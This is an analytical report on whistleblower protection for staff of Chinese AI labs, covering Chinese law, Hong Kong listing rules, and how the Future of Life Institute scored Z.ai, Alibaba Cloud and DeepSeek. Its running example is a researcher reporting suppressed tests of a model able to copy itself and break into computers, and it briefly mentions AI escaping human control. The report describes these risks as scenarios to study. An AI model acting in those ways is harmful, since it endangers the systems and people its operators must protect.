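She files a report under weak platform safety. She names the model, describes the results from memory and explains which team keeps the files. The trade-secret exception for reports to state bodies probably covers this. She also has to decide whether to give her name. Officials can ask a named reporter for details and may find her more credible. An anonymous report offers some protection, but if only five people at the lab have seen the results, managers may guess who sent it.

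Someone at the centre then has to recognise that the report is important. The centre itself handled 453,000 reports in April 2026, about 15,000 a day, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). Most reports nationwide go to the platforms, which handled about 95% of the 19.5 million reports on matters such as pornography, gambling and rumours in August 2025, according to 新华社's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). Staff who usually handle such material may not know what to do with a report about a model's ability to copy itself.

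If her report reaches the officials who supervise AI models, they can use Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires the lab to co-operate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide necessary technical support and data. They could ask for the test results, and they must keep any trade secrets and personal information confidential. Her report might succeed just by making the regulator aware of the danger.

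However, officials can punish the lab only for a violation, and its registration papers are the best place to look for one. A company must carry out a safety assessment before it offers a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Guangzhou's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists a self-assessment of algorithm safety among the documents for the related algorithm filing. If the researcher's lab wrote in these documents that its tests had found no serious risks, it gave the regulator false information. Officials could then warn or publicly criticise the lab and order it to correct the problem. They could suspend the service if the lab refused or the case was serious.

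The lab may also have violated the Cybersecurity Law, which requires providers of network products and services to promptly fix defects, vulnerabilities and similar risks and report them to the authorities. The researcher could argue that a dangerous capability is such a risk. The lab would reply that the rule covers weaknesses in its own product, and that a model that can attack other systems has no defect in this sense. The lab's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, but the law does not settle the point.

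If the lab's paperwork was accurate, officials who receive the report would know about a dangerous model but have no clear breach to punish. The national standard for generative-AI services, in force since November 2025, lists 31 safety risks. Most concern unlawful or discriminatory content, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The list does not include a model's ability to break into computers or copy itself. The lab may have run and passed every test the standard calls for, and not disclosed extra tests that went badly.

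Officials could still summon the managers for a talk and press them to withdraw the model. A Chinese company would have good reason to comply, since it needs the regulator's goodwill for its next release. But the officials decide whether to act, and the Interim Measures do not require them to tell the researcher what they decided. If the lab identifies her and dismisses her, she has to rely on ordinary labour law.

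She could improve her chances by first reporting the problem in writing inside the lab. According to CMS, directors and senior managers who ignore whistleblowers' allegations may breach their duty of diligence under the Company Law and have to compensate the company for its losses. Managers who know this have a reason to take her seriously. They might also choose to report the problem themselves, because Chinese law allows lighter administrative penalties for companies that do so.

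### Is FLI right that China has no framework?

The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that China lacks a framework for protecting whistleblowers, both in general and on AI safety specifically. The claim about AI safety is much better supported than the general one.

China has no rule that specifically protects an employee who reports a dangerous AI model. The Interim Measures deal with companies, users and the public. The regulator's AI reporting section contains no commitments to insiders. The ethics committees must accept complaints but have no clear duty to protect the people who make them. According to CMS, China also has no unified whistleblower law.

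The general claim is too strong, because besides the Work Safety Law, the Food Safety Law (Article 115) and the Drug Administration Law (Article 106) forbid companies to retaliate against staff who report them, including by dismissing them or changing their contracts. In a 2019 document, the State Council also told regulators to set up whistleblower systems, with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major risks. The document gives employees no enforceable right, but it helps explain why the sector schemes have multiplied.

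FLI's sentence also omits reporting rights that apply to AI companies today. Besides the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law (Article 12) lets anyone report violations of it. The authorities must keep the reporter's information confidential and protect her lawful rights. The Personal Information Protection Law (Article 65) lets anyone report unlawful handling of personal data. An engineer who found that her lab had trained a model on stolen medical records could use both laws. These provisions do not mention retaliation by employers, so they protect her job less well than her identity.

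American federal law also has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, only a patchwork of laws for particular industries and offences, yet FLI would hardly say that the United States has no "framework". The American laws are stronger in an important respect, because several of them let employees bring their own claims for reinstatement and back pay, while the Chinese provisions rely more on officials to act. California and Illinois also have rules on frontier AI, which China lacks.

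A more accurate summary would be that China has no general whistleblower law and no protection specific to frontier AI, but has confidentiality rules and sector laws against retaliation that cover some reports about AI companies. FLI had room to say this, since its background on Chinese incident reporting in the same edition runs to several paragraphs and discusses individual articles.

The omission should not have affected the scores for policy quality, because FLI bases those on companies' documents and survey answers. It could have raised or lowered the letter grades. A reviewer might excuse a Chinese company, thinking that the law gave it no basis for a policy, or might assume that its staff had no protection.

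The gap for AI may not be permanent. In July 2026 China's main planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. If the Standing Committee passed an AI law that banned retaliation, as the Work Safety Law does, the ban would bind courts and employers much more reliably than a departmental rule could.

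## Stock-exchange rules and the policies Chinese AI companies have published

Chinese law does not require most private labs to have a whistleblowing policy, but this changes when a lab sells shares to the public. Hong Kong's stock exchange asks listed companies for a policy, and mainland rules require listed companies to have a reporting system. The largest state-owned groups have a similar duty. Z.ai came under the Hong Kong rules in January 2026 and described a channel for whistleblowers in a report that April. FLI's whistleblowing evidence does not include the report.

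### Provision D.2.6 of the Hong Kong code

Under provision D.2.6 of the exchange's Corporate Governance Code, an appendix to its listing rules, a company "should establish a whistleblowing policy and system" for employees and for people who deal with it, such as customers and suppliers (quoted in MinterEllison, 2024). They can raise concerns confidentially and anonymously with the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts and internal controls. The company may choose another committee if most of its members are independent non-executive directors, who don't work for the company or have close ties to it.

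The provision has applied since 1 January 2022, according to KPMG's *Whistleblower 2022* (2022). The exchange revised the code in July 2025 but kept the provision's number. HKEX's *Corporate Governance Guide for Boards and Directors* (2026), from the group that runs the exchange, still cites D.2.6 for whistleblowing and D.2.7 for anti-corruption policies.

People can use the system to report "possible improprieties in any matter related to the issuer" (the listed company), not only fraud or accounting problems. Mondaq's *Whistleblowing Requirements to Be Implemented for Hong Kong Listed Companies* shows that the exchange had already proposed this scope in 2021. If the Beijing researcher's lab were listed in Hong Kong, a policy that followed D.2.6 should cover her report, because a decision to hide failed safety tests would be an impropriety related to the lab on any ordinary reading.

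### Comply or explain

A company can depart from D.2.6 if it says why. Charltons' *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rule Changes* (2025) sets out three levels of obligation in the code:

- **Mandatory disclosure requirements:** a company that does not meet them breaks the listing rules.
- **Code provisions, including D.2.6:** a company must comply or give a reasoned explanation for not doing so.
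- **Recommended best practices:** these are voluntary.

KPMG calls whistleblowing programmes a "mandatory" part of the code, and HKEX writes in its guide that companies are "required" to have a policy. Both overstate the rule. A small lab could instead explain in its annual report that it has no anonymous channel because its staff can speak directly to an independent director, and investors would decide whether that was good enough.

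In practice, a large AI company would find it awkward to explain why it had no policy at all. Lack of money would be hard to give as a reason. Z.ai, for example, raised HK$4.35 billion in its January listing, according to Mo and Chen in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

If a company ignores provision D.2.6, the exchange can discipline the company and its directors, but an employee cannot go to a labour tribunal to demand the policy that the provision describes. Once the company has adopted a policy as a binding staff rule, a tribunal can hold the company to it.

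### What the exchange expects a policy to contain

HKEX's guide is much more detailed than the code, but it isn't part of the listing rules, so a company can ignore it without explaining why. The table compares the guide's advice with FLI's criteria.

| Subject | HKEX's advice | What FLI looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The board, staff at all levels, subsidiaries, contractors, suppliers and customers | Much the same, plus former and prospective staff |
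| Anonymity | Convenient anonymous channels, perhaps with a note that a name helps the follow-up | Anonymous reports with secure two-way contact |
| Reports about top managers | A designated person who is senior and independent enough | A separate channel |
| Retaliation | A promise of protection | A ban with specific examples, and checks for 12 months |
| Speed | "Timely" handling | Confirmation in 7 days and feedback in 3 months |
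| Records | Secure, confidential storage | A secure case system, with rules on how long to keep reports |
| Training | Regular sessions that suit different levels of staff | The same, with special training for investigators |
| Publication | The company's website | A public policy that everyone it covers can find |
| Outside authorities | When the company should pass a report on | The employee's own right to report |

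The HKEX recommendation that matters most for the Index is that companies put their full whistleblowing policy on their website. A company that did so would reach or come close to FLI's top tier for transparency. FLI finds that none of the three Chinese companies has done this.

The last row shows that HKEX and FLI differ in purpose. HKEX wants the company to decide when a matter is serious enough to report to law enforcement, while FLI wants employees to be free to report it themselves. HKEX does not advise companies to protect disclosure to the media, make exceptions to confidentiality clauses or offer an appeal, and it does not mention AI safety.

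HKEX suggests that a policy specify how much evidence a whistleblower needs. A demanding standard could deter the researcher, who learned of the tests from a colleague and cannot be certain that the model is dangerous. A company could avoid this by asking for facts and sources rather than proof.

The guide also reflects the exchange's main concern, corruption. Its example of an outside authority is Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption, which planned to publish a framework for company integrity systems in 2026. A Beijing company that copied the guide would have to name mainland authorities for most of its staff and add the regulators that supervise AI.

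### The mainland rules

Two sets of mainland rules require reporting systems. The Basic Standard for Enterprise Internal Control, which the finance ministry and four other regulators issued in 2008, has applied to companies listed on the mainland since July 2009. The Measures for Compliance Management of Central Enterprises, in force since October 2022, apply to the large state-owned groups that the central government's asset regulator supervises.

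| | Hong Kong's D.2.6 | Mainland internal-control standard | State-enterprise measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with a primary listing in Hong Kong | Those listed on the mainland | Centrally administered state-owned groups |
| Can a company explain instead of complying? | Yes | No | No |
| Channel | The audit committee or a similar committee | A dedicated hotline | A reporting platform with a phone number, email address or postbox |
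| Identity | Confidential and anonymous reports | The company must set up a system to protect reporters | Strictly confidential |
| Retaliation | Not mentioned in the provision | Left to the company's protection system | Forbidden in any form |
| Deadlines | None | The company must set its own | None |
| Who must learn of it | HKEX's guide recommends the website | All employees | The group must announce the contact details |

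Article 43 of the internal-control standard is stricter than D.2.6 in some ways. A company must write down how it handles complaints and how long it may take, and it must have a system for protecting people who report. But it has to share these rules only with its employees. A company listed in Shanghai could comply fully and still be on FLI's lowest tier for transparency if it didn't publish the policy.

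The article doesn't limit what people may report, but it immediately follows one on fraud, which covers theft of company assets, false accounts and abuse of power by managers. A compliance department would naturally set up the hotline with those matters in mind. The lab's lawyers could add model safety in one sentence without breaching the standard.

The state-enterprise measures have the clearest ban on retaliation of the three. They also define compliance to include a group's own rules as well as laws, regulations and industry standards. If a state-owned telecoms group had an internal rule against releasing any of its language models that failed certain tests, reporting a breach of that rule would be an intended use of the platform, and the group could not lawfully punish an engineer for doing so. The measures also allow a reward if the report proves true.

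None of the three Chinese companies in the Index is a centrally administered state enterprise. But the internal-control standard would apply to Z.ai if it completes its planned second listing in Shanghai, and to DeepSeek if it lists there as reported. Each would then need a hotline and a system to protect whistleblowers, though the standard would not require any mention of AI safety.

### What Z.ai has published

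Z.ai filed its first annual report and first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report as a listed company on 19 April 2026, according to FinancialReports' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*. FLI kept collecting evidence for another 45 days.

Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), which covers 2025, describes whistleblowing under the heading of bribery and corruption. The company has a "Sunshine Management Committee" of senior managers, with a dedicated email address for reports. Z.ai says that this channel ensures anonymous reporting and protects people against retaliation. To encourage people to give their names, a special fund pays cash to whistleblowers who supply key evidence that the company verifies. The board's audit committee supervises the anti-corruption work, and the internal control and audit department co-ordinates it.

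Z.ai describes its policy in a few sentences, with no examples of retaliation, no deadlines and no right of appeal. It does not say whether the channel is open to former staff, although 445 people left the company in 2025. It also does not report how many messages the committee received. It says only that there was no litigation over bribery or corruption, which could be true however many messages came in.

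The Hong Kong rules help explain why the description is so narrow. The exchange's ESG reporting code calls for a description of a company's "whistle-blowing procedures", but lists this under anti-corruption. It also calls for the number of concluded corruption cases, but not of internal reports. Z.ai followed the order of the code, so it would naturally write about bribes, even if its staff could use the same email address for a safety concern.

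The choice of committee looks odd because D.2.6 calls for concerns to go to a committee that independent directors control. If only senior managers receive the emails, Z.ai would have to change the arrangement or explain it. The audit committee's general supervision might be enough if its members can also read the reports. The company had only three independent directors at the end of 2025, the minimum that Hong Kong allows, and one of them resigned in May.

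An explanation belongs in the Corporate Governance Report, which Z.ai (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) includes in its annual report. But companies declare their compliance for each accounting period, and Z.ai's shares began trading on 8 January 2026, after the 2025 period had ended. The 2026 annual report, due in spring 2027, will be the first to cover a period in which Z.ai was listed, so it will be a better test of how the company applies D.2.6.

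### Other channels at Z.ai

Z.ai describes several other ways for employees to speak up, none of them meant for whistleblowers. Staff can scan a QR code to join a discussion group about workflow and the office, or arrange to talk to a "Chief Service Officer", a direct channel to senior management. Each floor also has suggestion boxes in the toilets, which the company presents as a safe way to comment anonymously.

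A researcher at Z.ai could use one of these boxes to report suppressed test results, but she would have no promise of protection if someone recognised her handwriting. The person who opened the box might be expecting everyday workplace complaints. Investigators could not ask her follow-up questions, so the box fails FLI's test of two-way contact.

Z.ai's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee is a more promising place for her report. The committee reviews models before development and again before launch, and Z.ai says it sets up complaint and reporting channels at launch. Those channels seem to be for users, since Z.ai lists them next to service agreements and public-opinion monitoring. Z.ai does not say that the committee hears concerns from employees or protects employees who raise them.

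Z.ai may have more extensive whistleblowing arrangements than its ESG report describes, because the report lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. One of the standard's controls is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, and the accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. A company can omit a control if it justifies the decision, so the certificate doesn't prove that Z.ai has such a process, but the company probably has either the process or a written explanation of why it doesn't need one. Outsiders would learn more about AI safety from that document than from everything Z.ai has published on bribery.

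These are Z.ai's own claims, and some details are careless. For example, the company reports 937 employees in one place and a permanent staff of 1,094 in a footnote. The ESG report is good evidence that a reporting channel exists, because inventing one in a stock-exchange filing would be a foolish risk, but it does little to show that employees trust the channel.

### Would the ESG report have changed Z.ai's rating?

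The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was right that Z.ai had no public whistleblowing policy, since the company has described its arrangements but not published the policy itself. But FLI also told Z.ai that it had no clear "whistleblowing channel", although the ESG report had already described one in English and Chinese.

FLI should probably have put Z.ai on the middle tier for transparency, which is for companies that have made part of their policy public. Z.ai's channel is for corruption, but that should not rule it out, because FLI counted Meta's harassment policy as evidence and harassment is no closer to AI safety than corruption is.

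The effect on policy quality would be small. FLI's ratings of other companies show roughly what it gives for brief statements of this kind.

| Criterion | What Z.ai published | FLI's rating for something similar | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | An email address for anonymous reports | 2 for Mistral's anonymous channel | 2 |
| Scope | Bribery and corruption | 2 for Mistral's "potential issues or fraud concerns" | 2 |
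| Ban on retaliation | A general promise | 2 for Alibaba Cloud | 2 |
| Independent recipient | A committee of senior managers | 2 for Alibaba Cloud's compliance officer | 2 |

These four ratings would give Z.ai an average of 0.5 on channels, 0.29 on protections and 0.4 on investigation:

(0.5 + 0.29 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.24

FLI would have published this as 0.2. If it had also given 2 points each for coverage, ease of access and variety of channels, as it did for Alibaba Cloud, the score would have been 0.4. Z.ai's business ethics training for new staff might have added a little more. On any reasonable reading of the ESG report, Z.ai would have scored between 0.2 and about 0.5 instead of 0, though it still would have earned no points on AI safety.

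The effect on the letter grade is harder to predict. If the ESG report had raised Z.ai's governance grade from F to D-, the same as Alibaba Cloud's, Z.ai's overall score would have risen by about 0.1.

### What Z.ai lost by skipping the survey

Z.ai has declined the Future of Life Institute's questions about whistleblowing more than once. In a 2025 survey, the institute asked companies whether they had a whistleblowing policy and function for staff who work on frontier AI. A company could answer that it had none, or that it had a private one and explain why it was private. Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer", which skipped the rest of the section, so its response does not show whether it has a policy.

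Even weak answers would have earned points. xAI told FLI in the same survey that its human resources department ran the system and needed management's approval to investigate a report. The company did not allow anonymous reports, set no deadlines and protected only current employees. It still scored 2.32 in the Summer 2025 edition because it also said it covered several kinds of safety concern, protected honest mistakes and banned various forms of retaliation.

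On paper, Z.ai's email channel is better than xAI's system in at least one respect, because it accepts anonymous reports. If Z.ai's unpublished rules are otherwise roughly as good as xAI's, most of Z.ai's score of zero comes from its refusal to describe them. It might have had a reason to refuse. For example, if its policy covered only corruption, its answers about safety would have been embarrassing.

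### Alibaba's old code of ethics

FLI rated Alibaba Cloud on the code of ethics that Alibaba Group filed in 2014, the year the group listed in New York. According to FLI's summary, employees are to report violations of the law, the code or related company policies to a compliance officer, and the code forbids retaliation. The code covers more than the channel Z.ai describes, and FLI gave it 7 out of 10 for scope. It has nothing specific to AI safety, but an engineer could still use it if a hidden safety test broke a law or one of the group's policies.

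The code also mentions separate whistleblower rules and procedures, which Alibaba may update. FLI therefore rated a document that refers to the policy rather than the policy itself. The filing also predates the measures Alibaba took after the 2021 scandal, such as its hotline for sexual harassment.

Alibaba Cloud's zero for anonymous reporting almost certainly reflects a gap in the evidence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of companies listed in the United States, including foreign companies, to have a procedure for employees to complain about accounting confidentially and anonymously. Alibaba has therefore needed some kind of anonymous channel for as long as it has traded in New York. The zero follows FLI's method, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Alibaba's staff have to give their names when they report a concern.

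FLI's evidence on Alibaba's whistleblowing policy includes none of the newer documents that should be available. Alibaba has published an ESG report every year since 2022. In August 2024 it also converted its secondary listing in Hong Kong, which had exempted it from the governance code, into a primary one. It must now comply with provision D.2.6 of that code or explain why it doesn't. Under the exchange's ESG code, it is also expected to describe its whistleblowing procedures.

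They could have changed several items, most obviously anonymity, the number of channels and the detail on retaliation, but the gain would have been modest. Even a full 10 for anonymity would have raised Alibaba Cloud's score by only 0.25, from about 0.46 to 0.71. A single explicit promise to protect engineers who report suppressed safety tests could have added twice as much, but an anti-corruption policy cannot earn those points, however thorough it is.

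Alibaba Cloud could fix much of this by sending FLI the current whistleblower rules, confirming that they cover the cloud business and its Qwen model team, and answering the survey.

### DeepSeek and the companies outside the Index

FLI found no policy at DeepSeek either, and because the company is private, it has no obvious filing that FLI could have missed. Even after listing in Shanghai, DeepSeek could set up a proper hotline and still score 0 if it told only its staff about it.

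The same applies to Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, for as long as it stays private.

Tencent, SenseTime and MiniMax, which FLI does not grade, have primary listings in Hong Kong, so D.2.6 applies to all three. Each probably has a whistleblowing policy or explains in its annual report why it doesn't. The listing doesn't show whether a policy covers AI safety, and the exchange's emphasis on corruption gives some reason to doubt that it does. Baidu took a secondary listing in Hong Kong in 2021, which exempted it from the code, but its US listing required it to accept anonymous complaints about accounting.

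Chinese technology companies can be quite open about disciplining employees for corruption. In January 2023, Tencent announced that it had dismissed more than 100 employees over bribery and embezzlement in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how many people reported misconduct or how the company treated them. But a company that can publish how many employees it dismissed for corruption could also publish how many raised a safety concern and what happened to them afterwards.

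## The score a Chinese AI company could reach

An ordinary private AI lab in China could score at least 8.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy without breaking Chinese law. The highest score in the Summer 2026 edition of the Index is Anthropic's 5.7. Chinese law limits what a lab can promise on only four of the 29 sub-indicators, and a lab could still earn some points on each.

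### What Chinese law leaves open

In the table, "open" means a lab could lawfully promise everything the sub-indicator requires, and "limited" means the lab could lawfully promise only part of it. The law does not completely block any of the 29 sub-indicators. The ratings are for a lab that does no classified work.

| Group | Sub-indicator | Chinese law | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Information on external reports and a right to make them | Limited | Staff may report to Chinese authorities, but need approval to give mainland data to foreign enforcement bodies |
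| Protections | Disclosure to the media | Limited | A lab can release its own secrets, but not state secrets or intelligence |
| Protections | Safety exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses | Limited | A lab can waive its own rights, but not duties owed to the state or to customers |
| AI safety | Reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies | Limited | Reports within China raise few problems, but secrecy and export rules restrict reports abroad |
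| Channels | Coverage of staff, former staff, contractors and others | Open | A lab may extend its promises to anyone |
| Channels | A policy that is easy to find | Open | A lab must inform its staff and may also inform the public |
| Channels | Several ways to report internally | Open | The lab chooses its channels |
| Channels | Anonymous two-way reports | Open | The law permits anonymous reports |
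| Channels | A channel run by an outside provider | Open | No known ban, though data-protection duties apply |
| Channels | A separate channel for reports about executives | Open | A board committee can receive them |
| Channels | A broad but clear scope | Open | The lab decides what its policy covers |
| Protections | Confidentiality | Open | Privacy law supports it, with some legal exceptions |
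| Protections | A ban on retaliation, with examples | Open | Company rules can bind managers |
| Protections | Checks for retaliation for 12 months | Open | Internal procedure |
| Protections | A good-faith standard | Open | A lab can choose not to punish honest mistakes |
| Protections | Protection for staff who handle reports | Open | Company rules can cover them too |
| Investigation | An independent recipient | Open | The lab chooses who receives reports |
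| Investigation | Confirmation within 7 days | Open | Internal deadline |
| Investigation | Feedback within 3 months | Open | The lab can give the outcome without private details |
| Investigation | Independent and expert investigators | Open | The lab can hire them and bind them to secrecy |
| Investigation | A right to appeal | Open | A board committee can hear appeals |
| System governance | Measurement of outcomes | Open | Totals need not identify anyone |
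| System governance | Rules on keeping and deleting reports | Open | Privacy law already limits retention |
| System governance | A secure case system | Open | Privacy law already restricts access |
| System governance | Training | Open | Internal procedure |
| System governance | Outside audit and certification | Open | The usual data-protection duties apply |
| AI safety | Reports of broken safety commitments | Open | An internal report reveals nothing to outsiders |
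| AI safety | Reports of deception or suppressed test results | Open | Same reason |
| AI safety | Reports of poor risk management or pressure to release | Open | Same reason |

Chinese law comes closest to blocking protection for disclosures to the media, but a lab could still protect those that leave out legally restricted material. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives partial credit on this criterion. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI told FLI that the policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law, but the company still scored 5 out of 10.

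OpenAI also received 7 for its contract exceptions. Its confidentiality clauses can restrict public disclosure but exempt internal reports and reports to regulators. A Chinese lab could adopt almost the same exemption, so a score of 0 on this line would be harsh.

A change of wording makes it easier for Chinese companies to score on reports to AI safety bodies. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed the British and American institutes and "other international regulatory bodies" as recipients. The 2026 version names no country, so a policy that lets staff report to Chinese bodies could qualify. But a general right to contact the authorities may not be enough. OpenAI and Meta scored 10 and 8 for external reports but 0 for reports to AI safety bodies. A Chinese lab would do better if its policy mentioned AI risks explicitly and named the bodies that staff may contact.

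### Five hypothetical scores

FLI has not scored any hypothetical Chinese policies. The scores below come from applying its formula, the mean of the five group means, to assumed ratings. In every row, the lab gets 0 on all four limited lines, which is harsher than the law requires.

| Hypothetical policy | Channels | Protections | Investigation | System governance | AI safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
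| Full marks on all 25 open lines | 8.75 | 7.14 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| The best existing rating on each open line | 8.75 | 5.71 | 8.6 | 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| A copy of Anthropic's policy | 7 | 5.71 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| An anti-fraud policy with three AI safety promises | 5.13 | 3.14 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| An ordinary anti-fraud policy | 5.13 | 3.14 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The first row is the legal ceiling on these assumptions:

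(8.75 + 7.14 + 10 + 10 + 7.5) ÷ 5 = 8.7

No company is likely to reach the score in the first row soon, because it requires full marks for things that none of the nine companies has earned any points for, such as outside certification and a year of checks for retaliation. The second row is more realistic because it uses only ratings that at least one company has already received. A Chinese lab that combined those ratings would score 6.5 and lead the Index.

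The third row shows what would happen if a Chinese lab matched Anthropic's ratings on the open lines:

(7 + 5.71 + 3 + 0 + 7.5) ÷ 5 = 4.6

This score is just below Meta's 4.7. The lab would lose about 1.0 point on the four limited lines. DeepSeek and Z.ai are 5.65 points behind Anthropic, so Chinese law could explain less than a fifth of that gap, even on these harsh assumptions.

A Chinese lab would have to adapt Anthropic's published policy as well as translate it. The policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. A lab's version could instead cover breaches of its internal safety rules and any public commitments it has signed. It could also copy Anthropic's procedure for informal inquiries, which lets staff ask about a possible breach before they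 report one. That would suit the researcher in Beijing, who is not certain that her lab's model is dangerous.

The last row concerns a listed company that publishes a full policy on fraud and corruption but does not mention AI. It assumes these ratings, based on what FLI gave other companies where there is a close match:

- 10 each for ease of access, several ways to report, a separate channel for reports about executives, confidentiality and the good-faith standard
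- 8 for letting the board's audit committee receive reports
- 7 for coverage that leaves out former staff
- 2 each for anonymous reports, a scope limited to fraud, and a general ban on retaliation
- 0 for everything else

The result is 2.0, four times Alibaba Cloud's current score. This figure is for a company that publishes the policy itself. Z.ai's short description of its anti-corruption channel would probably earn 0.5 at most.

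The company would add 1.5 points to the anti-fraud policy's score by promising to protect staff who report broken AI safety commitments, suppressed test results or poor risk management. It could keep the same hotline and audit committee but would need investigators who understand AI. Meta is taking a similar approach. It has a general whistleblower policy and told FLI that it was developing a procedure for reports about its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks.

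### Promises a lab cannot keep

FLI rates what a policy promises, even if the company cannot deliver it. If a Chinese lab copied Anthropic's wording in full, including protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies, it might score 5.7 instead of 4.6. But if a researcher relied on that promise and emailed detailed test results to a foreign institute, the lab could not stop prosecutors from charging her.

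A reckless policy that omits the risk under secrecy law could therefore outscore an honest one. The honest policy would state that the lab will not punish an employee for a lawful report abroad and that secrecy law may still apply, and it would name whom to ask before she sends anything. It would serve her better because she could go to prison for relying on the reckless one.

FLI could fix this by giving full marks to a policy that protects whistleblowers as far as the law allows and explains any gaps the law forces it to leave. American labs already benefit from similar leniency. Anthropic cannot exempt its staff from American laws on classified information, yet it scored 10 for reports to AI safety bodies and 9 for contract exceptions.

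### A good policy and a poor grade

A good policy may not earn a good governance grade. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. For OpenAI, they cited the January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for a different reason.

Alibaba Cloud would face the same problem. Reviewers would still count the 2021 dismissals after it adopted a new policy, although they would give them less weight than recent cases. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no known cases against them, so reviewers would have less reason to doubt a good policy. But if a lab published a policy and then fired a researcher for using it, the lab would have a recent case of retaliation against it, and the policy would show which promise it had broken.

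If a new policy raised Z.ai's governance grade from F to B, the grade Anthropic received, Z.ai's overall score would rise to roughly 1.4, just above that of Meta, which is currently fourth with 1.32. Reviewers would probably want more than a policy before giving a B.

### Who would press a Chinese lab to publish?

Western labs have faced pressure from scandals, campaigners and new laws. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) noted that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after revelations about its non-disparagement clauses. The initiative then asked six American and European companies to publish theirs. Its founder, Karl Koch, argued that publication helps insiders and the public understand what protections exist and what is missing.

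Such pressure can have limited effect. By June 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the other five to have published a policy, and California's SB 53 may also have influenced it. One AI company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among the company's employees, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

The campaign did not target Chinese companies, and FLI has little leverage over a private company such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek could gain from publishing a whistleblowing policy, since FLI argues that prospective employees look at such policies, but this incentive is weak if competing employers in China do not publish theirs.

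Stock-market rules and investors may achieve more. Aiko Solar, a solar manufacturer listed in Shanghai, created its *Grievance, Complaint, and Report Management Policy* (2026) to support its environmental, social and governance (ESG) work. In the 17-page document, written in Chinese and English, the company promises confidential channels and objective investigations. This shows that a Chinese company can put a full reporting policy online, although Aiko Solar does not face the secrecy problems of an AI lab.

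Z.ai may soon have an opportunity to do the same. It says in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* that it plans to adopt a comprehensive ESG policy and hire outside consultants to improve its standards. It already lists AI ethics and security among its 22 most important ESG topics, so the new policy could reasonably cover reports about unsafe models.

### Are the criteria fair to Chinese companies?

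The Future of Life Institute itself makes some of the best arguments that its Index disadvantages Chinese companies. In the Summer 2025 edition, it cautioned that it was grading companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on their own rules.

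In the 2026 edition, FLI told reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they have other ways to engage with policy. DeepSeek, for example, helped draft the national security standard for generative AI, and Alibaba helped draft the standard for labelling AI-generated content. An index based mainly on published commitments could miss some of this work.

One argument for common criteria is that a model that helps attackers shut down power stations is equally dangerous whether it comes from Beijing or San Francisco, and employees in either place may be the first to know. Blueprint for Free Speech, which joined AIWI's campaign, says that AI needs whistleblowers because its risks include systems escaping human control. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, argues that when companies don't publish their policies, staff and the public have to trust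 them to deal with concerns properly. FLI says that its grading scales set the same expectations regardless of a company's size or location.

The objection about regulation is fair for much of the Index but weaker for whistleblowing. A Chinese company may not need to promise to label AI-generated content if the law already requires labels. The Future of Life Institute reported in the Index's Winter 2025 edition that reviewers had credited Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation required. But no Chinese AI rule protects a researcher from dismissal for reporting a dangerous model, so her employer's promises matter more.

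The cultural objection also goes too far. Chinese companies disclose a great deal when investors or regulators expect it. Z.ai, for example, publishes its annual water use, 20,035.5 tonnes, because Hong Kong's ESG code asks for such figures. The company, then called Zhipu AI, also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Since it signed voluntarily, it can hardly object that voluntary commitments are a foreign custom.

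The critics' case is stronger on disclosure to the media. FLI's wording closely follows the EU directive, and even the international ISO standard scored only 3 on this criterion, so the criterion is a poor test of whether a Chinese company follows worldwide good practice. But it has little effect on the score, since full marks would add less than 0.3.

Dropping all four limited lines, the criteria that fit Chinese law worst, would not help the Chinese companies much either. DeepSeek and Z.ai would still score 0. Alibaba Cloud would rise from 0.46 to 0.53, which still rounds to 0.5, while Anthropic would rise from 5.65 to 5.8. The Chinese companies score low mainly because FLI gives any company 0 where it has no information. The three companies have published little or nothing about their policies and did not describe them in the survey.

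### Should Chinese regulators count as recipients?

The fairest change would be to give a Chinese company's policy full marks for external reporting if it protects employees who report to Chinese authorities. SB 53 protects employees in California who report to American authorities, and FLI does not expect American companies to refer employees to regulators in Beijing. Chinese regulators can also demand a lab's test results and press it to withdraw a model, which a foreign institute cannot do.

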